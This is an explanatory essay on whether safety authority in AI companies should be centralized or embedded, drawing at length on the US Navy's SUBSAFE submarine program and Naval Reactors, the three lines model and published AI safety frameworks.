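# Centralized versus embedded safety authority in companies building advanced AI

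## What safety authority is and where it can sit

Safety authority is the power to decide whether a hazardous product is safe enough to build, use or sell, and to enforce that decision over objections. Navies, oil companies, aircraft makers and banks have long had to settle who holds it. Companies that build advanced AI face the same problem, since their systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could act in ways their operators do not control. People usually describe the choice as one between centralized authority, held by a separate safety department, and embedded authority, held by safety specialists within the teams that build the product.

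Suppose a company has finished training a new model and its product managers want to release it next month. Testers have found that the model gives novices some real help with a dangerous pathogen. Engineers have added a filter that stops most of the requests it should. Who has the authority to approve the release, and who can block it?

Outsiders often cannot tell from what companies publish who has the final decision or a veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. Ten of the twelve companies earned at least half marks for describing how they reach a go or no-go decision, but the paper still found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Eight scored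 zero for having an executive whose job is risk. The scores measure only documents, and a company may run a stricter process than it publishes. Still, a company can evidently describe its procedure in some detail without making clear who can refuse. Part of the problem is that "authority" can mean several different powers.

### Six powers under one name

In the example, somebody wrote a requirement, such as that the filter must stop 99 of every 100 requests for help with pathogens. Somebody built the filter, and somebody tested it and reported that it stops 97. Somebody can approve a waiver, a recorded permission to depart from a requirement, so that the model can be released at 97. Somebody signs the certificate, the formal statement that the model meets its safety requirements and may go into use. Somebody may also be able to halt the release until the filter improves, whatever the others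 have done.

One person can hold all six powers (writing the requirements, doing the work, checking it, approving waivers, signing the certificate, stopping the process), or each can belong to a different person. At a young company, a single research lead might hold them all. Older industries tend to split them, and one common split gives the requirements and the waivers to people who have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Engineers call that combination technical authority. In SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, the technical authority supplies the acceptable options and others choose among them, according to Leveson's *Designing an Effective SMS* (2025).

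The power to grant waivers usually gets too little attention. Whoever holds it can change the requirements one case at a time, including when schedule pressure is greatest. If waivers are easy to get, even a strict rule is lenient in practice.

The power to stop differs from the other powers, especially the power to advise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines who in a company can stop the training or deployment of a system, and does not count people who can only recommend a halt or request a delay. The person who can stop a system need not be the one who signs off on it. Before a rocket launch, every station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad. On a Toyota assembly line, workers who certify nothing can still pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. An organization can thus require many people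 to agree before it proceeds, while letting any one of them stop it.

The power of a safety authority also depends on when it can act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time someone is asked to certify the release, those earlier choices may have made it almost inevitable. Someone with an absolute veto over the release but no say in the training run therefore has less power than it might seem.

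### Five places to put them

Each of the six powers can sit in any of five places, at least in principle.

| Place | Where the people work | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff under line management | In the building team | The managers responsible for delivery, cost and schedule |
| Embedded staff under a central function | In the building team | The head of safety |
| Separate central function | In a department of their own | The head of safety, who has a separate management line |
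| Board committee | Outside day-to-day management | The full board |
| Outsider with access | Inside or outside the building | Another organization, such as an evaluator or a regulator |

The phrase "centralized or embedded" is misleading because "embedded" fits two of these rows. The phrase conflates where people work with whom they answer to. Two safety researchers might sit at neighboring desks, attend the same meetings and read the same test results, while the head of model training writes one researcher's appraisal and the head of safety writes the other's. Their work looks the same from the outside, but they are in quite different positions when one of them wants to object. Similarly, a large safety department on its own floor looks centralized, but line management controls it if its chief reports to the executive in charge of products.

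The word "embedded" has long caused confusion. In *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a National Research Council committee advising NASA used it for checkers who report to the same level of management as the developers. NASA used it for nearly the whole development process, including the agency's own reviews, which the committee complained had proved "very confusing".

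Safety authority can sit with a board committee. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts risk management from older industries to AI, the board is the only body that oversees senior management's decisions. If the chief executive wants to release a model over the objections of a head of safety who reports to them, the board can overrule the chief executive. The weakness is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information, as Schuett (2022) observes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

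Outside reviewers can judge only what a company lets them see, so their work depends heavily on access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four levels of access: structural information, such as policies and organization charts; procedural information, such as internal reports; operational information, including staff interviews and incident records; and technical information, including logs and code. Deeper access gives better assurance but raises the risk that secrets leak, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit it, along with some less legitimate ones. In-house reviewers reduce the security problem but are less independent. Access also does not include the power to halt work, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe today's independent evaluators as able to look and warn but not stop. They want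 an otherwise external supervisor who works inside the laboratory with an employee's access, is paid from a pooled fund outside it, and can halt a short list of actions.

### Three kinds of independence

If where a checker sits does not determine whether they are independent, other criteria are needed. The National Research Council committee, which studied the checking of flight software by people other than the developers, divided independence into three parts. The committee's definitions apply to any product.

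Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. They should also use or build their own tools or, where that is impractical, test the shared tools separately in case an error in one misleads both groups. An AI evaluator who runs the developer's test suite with the developer's settings gives up some of this independence, even if the evaluator is honest.

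Managerial independence means that an organization separate from those developing the product is responsible for checking it. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work, and which problems to pursue. The committee also wanted them to present their findings to the developers and higher management at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to soften the message first.

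Financial independence means that someone outside the development program controls the reviewers' budget. Without it, a program manager can move funding away from an inconvenient reviewer instead of overruling them.

A safety group can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director. But the Shuttle program office funded part of the safety office's checking work, a dependence that an organization chart would not have shown.

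The committee then ranked four common arrangements. In the "classical" form, the checkers have all three kinds of independence. For example, one naval laboratory wrote the software for the Navy's Trident submarines and a separate one checked it. In the "modified" form, a different company does the checking, but a single manager directs and funds both companies. "Internal" checkers are part of the developer's organization but report to a different level of its management. "Embedded" checkers report to the developers' own managers and, strictly, have none of the three kinds of independence; any independence they show comes from their own diligence and integrity. NASA's software handbook still uses the same three kinds, which it calls technical, managerial and cost.

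### The three lines model

Outside engineering, companies usually describe the division of these jobs with the three lines model, still often called by its older name, the three lines of defense. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line is the people who deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security who support, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, examines how well the other two manage risk and reports to the board, which hires and fires the chief auditor. In terms of the six powers, the first line does the work, the second sets standards and monitors compliance with them, and the third checks independently. ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, treats this division as the core of the model. In July 2026 the IIA replaced its position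 paper with a new Statement of Position. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged.

The lines are roles and need not match departments, so one team, or even one person, may have duties in both the first and the second. In Schuett's example, a legal department belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance and to the second if it only writes opinions. In an AI company, Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line, with the chief technology or chief scientific officer at the top; a risk team and the lawyers in the second, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process; and an internal audit team in the third. Schuett says companies should arguably avoid giving the second-line role to their technical safety researchers, since such teams rarely see themselves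 as responsible for risk management.

In this model, management is responsible for managing risk and so holds the power to stop a release. Internal auditors protect their independence by refusing to make management's decisions, so the most independent employees in the company cannot block a release. They can tell the board that the release process is defective, and the board can act. The second line is closer to the decision and less independent. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". A direct line to the board can still give them a degree of independence, and some financial regulators require such a line.

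In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, which Schuett cites, 75 percent of respondents familiar with the model said that their organizations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit, considered separately, does. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Critics of the model also say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really responsible. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit but concedes that senior management can capture it.

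### The case for each side

People who favor embedded safety staff argue that they know the system better and can act earlier. A specialist who works with the designers hears about a risky choice while it is still a proposal and can get it changed by talking to them. The US Air Force told the National Research Council committee that the farther its checkers stood from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Checkers from inside the company also need less time to learn the system. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT with 45 years in the field, describes a "culture of paperwork" in which a separate group produces safety documents but has little contact with the designers and so has little effect on the design. She recommends making safety part of engineering and putting safety expertise in every group that makes safety-related decisions, but she also wants independent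 oversight. The argument for embedding is stronger for AI if the most important decisions come long before release, because a reviewer who arrives at the end is too late to influence them.

The opposing case is that refusing can harm a person's career. If the manager who owns the launch date also decides your pay, your next project and your promotion, saying no takes courage, which staff will sometimes lack. Staff with a separate management line can refuse without endangering their careers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has made a similar argument for centralization, based on the accidents at the oil company BP. Rosenbacke and colleagues test whether a supervisor is independent by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

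Embedded checkers may miss problems even when they aren't afraid to dissent. The National Research Council committee warned that these checkers, who share the developers' checklists and meetings, may approve a faulty group decision without realizing it. Protections for dissenters don't help someone who has come to see the problem as the team does. At NASA, independent checkers with new tools and perspectives found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

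A separate reviewer may see only what the builders choose to show, perhaps without realizing it, and then the freedom to refuse is of little use. An embedded specialist may see everything and keep quiet. Having staff sit with the builders but answer to a central function is an attempt to avoid both problems, though these staff still need the daily goodwill of colleagues whose work they may have to block. How much this dependence matters is determined by whether, in practice, reviewers more often stay silent about problems they know of or fail to learn of them.

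## SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program

The US Navy uses SUBSAFE to certify that a submarine can keep seawater out and can return to the surface if some gets in. The Navy created the program in June 1963, 54 days after USS Thresher sank, killing everyone aboard. About 40,000 people work under its rules, many of them employees of private shipyards. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson calls the program "a shining example" of accident prevention.

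SUBSAFE appeals to people deciding where to put safety authority because the Navy gave the power to refuse to people who do not answer for cost or schedule, and kept it with them for decades. The actual division of powers is more complicated, and so is the evidence that the arrangement prevents accidents.

### The loss of Thresher

Thresher, launched in 1960, was the first of its class and the most advanced American submarine of its day. On April 10, 1963, after a long stay in the shipyard, it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast, killing the 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians aboard.

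Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the program's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the loss of USS *Thresher* in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The exact cause is unknown, but one or more brazed joints, which hold pipes together with a melted silver alloy instead of a weld, probably failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray shorted out electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze and restricted the flow.

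The shipyard had some warning. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last yard period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. If the untested joints were no better, more than 400 bad ones went to sea. The inspectors could check and report, but they worked on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, so the testing could not hold up the ship, and their findings did not stop anything. The investigators also found that records of the work and materials were incomplete or missing, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, so a reviewer could not have relied on them to tell which joints were sound.

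The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. In December 1963 it issued a certification criterion that set design requirements, a process for certifying each submarine and a process for keeping the certificate valid. It amended the criterion 37 times over the next 11 years and turned it into a manual in 1974.

The physical changes were large. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of participants' recollections for the fiftieth anniversary, includes an officer's account of a refit at Electric Boat, the Connecticut submarine builder. The yard X-rayed every brazed joint and had to replace many. It also fitted valves that could close the hull openings even if the main hydraulic system failed, and a new blow system that sent air straight into the ballast tanks. Another officer recalls that the refit of USS Plunger took 25 months and cost more than $125 million. The new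 equipment could also be dangerous. During trials of the blow system in 1964, USS Trigger rolled about 70 degrees, and a crewman later reflected that a system meant to prevent another loss like Thresher's might have sunk his own boat.

### A narrow purpose

SUBSAFE is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. It does not cover fire, weapons, electrical hazards or the success of the mission. A separate organization, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the reactor. Leveson thinks people accept the program partly because it limits the extra rigor to work that affects whether the crew gets home.

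SUBSAFE applies within a "certification boundary" that includes every structure, system and component critical to watertightness or recovery. A set of boundary books for each class of submarine shows which parts those are, so a worker can look up whether a given valve is covered. Contractors have more freedom outside the boundary, but inside it the Navy generally tells them how to do the work as well as what to achieve. Program managers cannot adapt these rules to suit their own projects without approval from both the technical authority and the safety office.

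The certification boundary changes with the technology. When the Virginia class replaced mechanical steering links with electronic controls, the SUBSAFE manual did not fit software and circuitry, so the Navy wrote a separate certification regime modeled on it. Engineers had to define which hardware and software were critical to safety and draw up a boundary book for them while preparing the first ship for sea trials.

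### One submarine from contract to sea

A new submarine takes about five years to build, and its design and building contracts impose the SUBSAFE requirements from the start. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* and Leveson's book describe parts of the process, but the fullest account is *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange* (NASA, 2002), which reports what NASA engineers found when they visited Navy offices and shipyards to study the program.

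The Navy certifies four things: design, material, fabrication and testing. The drawings and boundary books record the approved design. Material control covers each part from the purchase contract through delivery, marking and storage to installation. In fabrication, the yard must qualify the procedure for welding high-strength steel, for example, and each welder must then train in that procedure and pass a formal test. Gauges and sensors also need calibration. Testing starts with single components and progresses to whole systems, using methods such as X-rays and, for some parts, destructive testing of samples.

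Each step produces what the program calls objective quality evidence: weld records, test forms, assembly records, waivers and the signatures of the people who did the work. The term covers any statement of fact about quality that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. Estimates of the probability of failure do not count, because they usually cannot be verified. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks this evidence, no matter how skilled the worker or how good the work.

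The Supervisor of Shipbuilding, a Navy office at the private yard, checks each hull section and its records as the yard completes it. Headquarters then sends its own auditors. A first certification audit may look at the pressure hull, valves and piping. A final one takes place four to six weeks before the crew first operates the submarine. Auditors sample the records broadly and trace a few critical components through all their paperwork. They record every departure from the requirements on a card, and the yard must resolve the problems on certain cards to the Navy's satisfaction before the next stage.

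The crew next conducts a fast cruise, running the submarine at the pier as if it were at sea, cut off from the shore. To get permission for sea trials, the program manager collects the documents against a checklist and presents them to the certifying official, with the technical authority's representative and the safety office present. The official must confirm that everyone concurs and must hear any dissent. The trials then take the submarine to its limits in small steps. A second review follows the trials and must be completed before the Navy authorizes unrestricted operations. The process usually takes about three months from the start of fast cruise to delivery.

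### Keeping the certificate

A submarine's certificate describes its condition on the day of signing, and any later repair could make it inaccurate, so the Navy uses a process called re-entry control. Anyone who opens a system inside the SUBSAFE boundary needs authorization, a written instruction and a record. The people who authorize, perform and certify the work sign for it. An independent party reviews the record, and the job stays open until every test and certification is complete. Re-entry control begins when a component passes its first inspection before testing and continues for the life of the submarine. Separate maintenance cards set periodic inspections for parts that wear or corrode. If the crew or yard misses one, headquarters can forbid the submarine to dive unless it grants a waiver.

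After a major overhaul, headquarters audits the submarine again. For yard periods of less than six months, the yard's own quality staff and the fleet audit the work instead, and headquarters later examines whether the yard's process is sound.

It does this through functional audits, which examine organizations rather than ships. Auditors review the policies and practices of a shipyard, design office or fleet command and watch work in progress. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, a 2012 slide deck by Rear Admiral David Duryea, says that each authorized firm or yard is audited every two years and stays on the approved list only if the results are satisfactory. People from the field also audit headquarters. A typical team has 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. These auditors know the work and are hard to mislead on technical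 matters. They are also colleagues who will be audited in turn, which might make them either fair or lenient.

Audits cannot catch everything, so the program also depends on people reporting their own errors. Facilities must tell headquarters about significant problems within 24 hours. The Portsmouth yard held about 140 formal reviews of non-nuclear mistakes a year. Managers there did not punish honest errors, but a worker who concealed one could face discipline.

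### Three parties and one signature

The Navy calls its division of authority the separation of powers, or less formally the three-legged stool. The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority, a headquarters engineering directorate, owns the requirements. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office, here the safety office, runs the program and audits compliance. Sorted by the six powers set out earlier, a new submarine looks like this:

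| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Technical authority |
| Doing the work | Shipyard and suppliers, managed by the program manager |
| Checking the work | Shipyard, Supervisor of Shipbuilding and safety office |
| Approving waivers | Technical authority, after consulting the program manager and safety office |
| Signing the certificate | Program Executive Officer for Submarines |
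| Stopping certification | Program manager, technical authority or safety office, each alone |

The executive in charge of buying submarines, to whom the program managers report, signs the certificate for a new submarine. The deputy commander for undersea warfare signs it after a major overhaul. The safety office can hold up the signature until someone resolves its objection, but it does not sign the certificate and cannot send a submarine to sea. There is a good argument for keeping the signature outside the safety office. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy, told Congress after the loss of Thresher that only a single individual can hold responsibility. An executive who signs cannot later say that safety was another department's responsibility, and an office that never signs has no approval of its own to defend when new evidence appears.

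Every facility that performs SUBSAFE work has a local program director, who checks compliance there and is accountable to the safety office for it. The program thus combines a central safety office with people close to the work, and the Supervisor of Shipbuilding adds a government presence inside the private yards.

By the National Research Council's test, the safety office's managerial independence was incomplete. For new submarines, the reporting lines were formally separate. Program managers reported to the program executive and through that office to an assistant secretary of the Navy, while the safety office reported through the submarine directorate to the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command. But NASA noted that in 2002 one admiral was both program executive and head of the submarine directorate. He was therefore the superior of both the people building the submarines and the people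 auditing them, and he signed the certificates. For submarines in service, the overlap was permanent, because the program managers, the safety office and the technical representative at the certification meeting all belonged to the directorate whose head signed the certificates.

Other features compensated. Final authority over the requirements sat in a different directorate, so the submarine directorate could not relax a rule on its own. A committee of admirals from several directorates oversaw the program. The safety office was also fairly safe from budget cuts because, as NASA's team put it, "no certification, no submarine". Half a century after Thresher, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) still used a simple diagram of three parties around a certifying authority, which omits these protections.

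In *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, Robert Frick, the program executive who certified USS Seawolf in the 1990s, recalls the safety office using its stop power. The Secretary of the Navy had threatened to fire Frick and others because the commissioning might be delayed. Frick replied that the Secretary could do so, but Seawolf would not go to sea until its safety was assured. At the certification meeting, nearly everyone said the ship was ready. Frick then asked the head of the safety office, who ignored the stares and answered "No". Frick is describing his own part in these events, years later and with evident pride. Even if his account is accurate, the safety office had the support of an executive who had already told his political superior that he would wait. Refusing would have been harder under a weaker executive, even with the same rules. Leveson likewise holds that the structure works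 only because top management backs it.

A technical authority must also know enough to disagree with the builders. In the late 1990s the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It got permission to hire above its normal limits and by 2002 had hired 1,000, for a net gain of 300, so that veterans could train their successors before leaving. Even so, Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he worried about the command's ability to provide adequate technical support and oversight. As headquarters shrank, the technical authority had also let the yards and their supervisors decide whether to allow some departures from the requirements, within written limits.

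### What the loss record can show

The best-known evidence for SUBSAFE is a comparison of submarine losses before and after 1963. Sullivan testified that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one afterwards. That one, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy had still not lost a certified submarine by March 2019, according to *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019).

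Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, allowed a shorter one and deferred the required SUBSAFE inspections. The Navy wanted its submarines back quickly to meet Cold War demands, and SUBSAFE's own quality standards had made some parts scarce. The Navy also did not install the improved valve controls and blow system that it had judged necessary after Thresher. These decisions may not have caused the loss. Leveson reports that the wreckage pointed to one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding inside the hull, a hazard outside the program's scope, though some people blame a Soviet attack. The loss is therefore weak evidence about the certified design. The decision to defer the inspections is more troubling, because a veto over certification is of limited use if a superior can send the ship to sea without a certificate.

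The average of one loss every three years also hides a large change over time. Leveson dates each loss in a chart, which lists fifteen rather than Sullivan's sixteen and prints one submarine's name twice. Grouping her dates gives this:

| Period | Years | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1927 | 13 | 7 |
| 1928–1938 | 11 | 0 |
| 1939–1944 | 6 | 5 |
| 1945–1963 | 19 | 3 |
| 1964–2018 | 55 | 1 (Scorpion) |

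After the Second World War the rate had already fallen to about one loss every six years, half the average for 1915–1963. The Navy would have expected to lose about 17 submarines in the 55 years from 1964 at the 1915–1963 rate, but about nine at the postwar rate. Some accounts give a higher earlier rate, such as the one loss every two to three years in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, which would imply 18 to 27 losses. The Navy actually lost one submarine, well below all these figures.

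The postwar figure, however, rests on only three sinkings. If the yearly risk had stayed the same from 1915 to 2018, the chance that at least fifteen of the sixteen losses would fall in the first 49 years would be about 1 in 9,000, so something clearly changed between the two halves of the record. For the four losses in the 74 years starting in 1945, the same assumption gives a chance of about 1 in 20 that three or more would fall in the first 19 years. This comparison still favors the program, because the earlier period ends with the loss of Thresher, which led the Navy to create it. If the earlier period stops just before Thresher and the count excludes that loss, the chance rises to about 15 percent. Losses have fallen since 1945, but these figures alone are not enough to rule out luck.

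The loss figures are even weaker evidence that SUBSAFE was the cause. The early submarines were small diesel boats, and the worst six years coincided with a world war. Nuclear power, better steel and safer equipment arrived over the same decades as the program. A fair comparison would also count losses per submarine at sea, since more boats mean more chances of an accident. Construction fell in the early 1990s from five submarines a year to one every two years. Of the three postwar sinkings, only Thresher was a clear case of the failure SUBSAFE was built to prevent. USS Cochino was lost after a battery explosion and fire, and USS Stickleback after a collision with another ship.

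The Navy also introduced the program's organization together with new hardware, so a count of sinkings cannot separate their effects. The better valves and blow systems fitted after Thresher might have provided much of the benefit even without independent reviewers. But hardware decays and people take shortcuts, so it is plausible that only discipline keeps the valves working 30 years later.

Individual accidents offer more direct evidence. In January 2005 USS San Francisco, then 26 years old, ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and others were injured, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked and the submarine returned to port under its own power. These are the capabilities that SUBSAFE certifies. However, the submarine's design deserves some of the credit, and the people who cite the case are mostly those who run the program.

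The near-loss of USS Dolphin, a research submarine, is evidence on the other side. In May 2002 it took on water in rough seas off San Diego, and flooding and fires forced the crew to abandon ship. Sullivan estimates that it was about two minutes from losing the buoyancy it needed to stay afloat. Everyone survived, but the submarine would have been lost if the crew had been slower to shut the last hatch. Investigators found that the Navy had not strictly controlled changes to the boat for more than 35 years, that responsibility for it was partly split between the research office and the fleet, and that temporary alterations had weakened its defenses. The Navy later extended Dolphin's SUBSAFE boundary to include the features that should have kept the water out.

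### Failures inside the program

SUBSAFE ran for 22 years with written requirements, signed records and audits before it gained an independent safety office in September 1985. No certified submarine has sunk before or since, so the loss record cannot show what the office added.

The Navy created the office because the rest of the system was deteriorating. In 1984 headquarters ordered an evaluation of the whole program. The new office's audits then found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and a series of incidents raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior specialists, who visited submarine facilities between 1986 and 1988. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made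 the review more urgent.

According to *Engineering a Safer World*, part of the trouble was that before 1986 auditors looked only at individual ships, never at shipyards or headquarters, and had come to assume that a ship that passed once would pass again. The functional audits every two years date from this reform. The Navy also concluded that the office verifying compliance must have equal standing with the program managers and the technical authority. Annual training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In a 2019 lecture reported by McKnight, Sullivan said this is because after a couple of generations the people in charge have never lived through a disaster.

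The reforms left gaps in oversight. Jess Schrum, who took over the safety office in 1993, recalls that Electric Boat was having some SUBSAFE work contracted through a different set of Navy offices specifically to escape oversight and audit. In 1996, headquarters began issuing a list of organizations authorized to do SUBSAFE work, which Schrum says was meant to prevent this. Duryea instead attributes the list to a shortage of capacity at the submarine yards that year. The list covered repair and maintenance aboard submarines, but suppliers of new material were exempt because the purchasing process was expected to ensure their compliance.

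The worst known deception in the program's supply chain came from such a supplier. Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast steel parts for submarine hulls. According to the US Justice Department, the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to pay for extra checks and maintenance. By their dating, the fraud began in the same year the Navy opened its independent safety office. The Navy and its shipbuilders audited suppliers, but the certificates were in order, and comparing signed records with the requirements does not detect false numbers that meet them. An auditor would have had to repeat the tests or compare the laboratory's raw results with the certificates to detect the fraud. It came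 to light when another foundry employee noticed altered test records.

Newport News in Virginia, one of the two yards that build American submarines, has had repeated welding problems. When Northrop Grumman owned the yard, a weld problem led the Navy to tie up the first three Virginia-class submarines and then widen the investigation to other submarines and aircraft carriers, Fein reported in *Defense Daily*. In September 2024 the yard, by then part of Huntington Ingalls Industries, disclosed a new set of faulty welds. Its president said some welders had knowingly violated procedures, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The company told investors that fewer than two dozen welders had failed to follow procedures consistently, Janes reported. *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) listed two newly commissioned submarines among the vessels involved,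 and the Navy and the company referred the matter to the Justice Department.

An early report in Stars and Stripes (2024) described the affected components on ships in service as noncritical, so the case is not evidence that the SUBSAFE boundary was breached. In both this case and the Bradken case, people who worked alongside those responsible caught the deception. Other shipbuilders at the yard discovered the bad welds, and a colleague in the Bradken laboratory exposed the false tests.

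## Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is responsible for the submarine reactors that SUBSAFE doesn't cover. Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The program designs the Navy's reactors, oversees their construction, trains their operators and disposes of the reactors when they are retired.

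People often cite Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE together, partly because NASA studied them together. NASA (2003) followed its volume on SUBSAFE with a second on Naval Reactors. At a hearing that year, a Navy representative said the comparison covered two high-risk, successful activities (transcript published by the Department of Energy).

SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors follow nearly opposite principles. SUBSAFE splits its powers among three parties, while at Naval Reactors a single director is responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe. Strictly speaking, Naval Reactors has no technical authority, because nobody in it is responsible for the requirements without also being responsible for cost and schedule. It has no reactor accidents on its record, which counts against the view that builders and safety authorities must always be separate.

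### One director in two departments

The Navy designed and operated the ships, but the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, was responsible for nuclear research, so Rickover set up a joint program with authority in both. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement for his successors.

Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one person heads both the Navy's and the Energy Department's halves of the program. The director can be a civilian or an officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. An officer who gets the job is nominated for the rank of four-star admiral. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and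 has direct access to both Secretaries. These rules make the director hard to pressure, because a Navy Secretary who wanted a ship sooner could not remove the director without the Energy Secretary's agreement.

The director's duties run from research and design through purchasing, construction, certification and overhaul to disposal, and include reactor safety and the power to prescribe and enforce safety standards. The director therefore controls at least four of the six powers: the requirements, the work, the checking and the certificate. The order does not mention waivers, but a director who sets the standards can presumably also relax them.

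Congress wrote the order into law in 1984 and again in 1999. By statute, the director is also a deputy administrator in the Energy Department agency that manages the country's nuclear weapons (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*). In December 2025 Congress moved the main provision into the part of the US Code that deals with the armed forces. The new section keeps the order in force "until changed by law" (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025), so a president cannot withdraw it without Congress.

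### Safety without a safety department

In October 2003 the House Science Committee, which was looking into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, asked the director, Admiral Frank Bowman, how his program stayed safe. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman (2003) answered that safety was "mainstreamed", meaning that everyone from equipment suppliers to the fleet was responsible for it, rather than a separate department that tried to impose its oversight on everyone else. He recalled startling an audience at a military equal-opportunity institute by saying he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organization would not need specialists to remind managers to do what was right.

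The program applies the same reasoning to radiation. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender write in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) that radiological control staff cannot always ensure good work by themselves, so production workers and every level of management have to be involved. About 70,000 people work at the six shipyards that handle nuclear ships. No safety department could watch them all, and a worker who thinks safety is that department's job may take less care when its staff are not watching.

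Bowman nevertheless kept a small section for reactor plant safety analysis, an apparent contradiction that he raised himself. The section's staff deal with outside bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and bring back good practices. They maintain the computer models for safety analysis and remember past problems that others may have forgotten. They also provide a last independent check against "normalizing" threats to safety, which means coming to accept a warning sign because nothing bad has happened yet. Engineers who work on a design every day are badly placed to notice themselves doing this.

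The section is only partly independent by the National Research Council's criteria. Its analysts are separate from the engineers who design each component, but both groups answer to the director and get their funding from the same program. Bowman did not list blocking decisions among the section's tasks.

Safety is "mainstreamed" in the program, but the program also has plenty of other checkers. Mueller and colleagues write that in each shipyard, an organization separate from the radiological control staff audits the processing of radioactive waste. Headquarters representatives who work full time at the yard also conduct audits, and headquarters specialists make periodic inspections. Unlike in SUBSAFE, a disagreement between the builders and the headquarters checkers goes to one person, who is in charge of both.

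### How the headquarters works

In 2003 about 380 people at headquarters, including administrative staff, oversaw 103 reactors. Some 50 people reported directly to Bowman, far more than most executives would accept. They included the heads of the technical sections and the field representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. The field representatives were embedded staff who reported to a central function. In slides presented that year, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program said one reason for this arrangement was to identify concerns immediately.

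Suppose a pump in a submarine's reactor plant starts to wear faster than its designers expected. The captain has to report regularly to the director on the plant, so the news can reach the director without passing through several layers of management. Engineers at headquarters first work out which repairs are technically acceptable, then which of those fit the budget and schedule. If none fits, Bowman said, the program asks for more time or money. SUBSAFE follows the same order, but at Naval Reactors one organization takes both steps.

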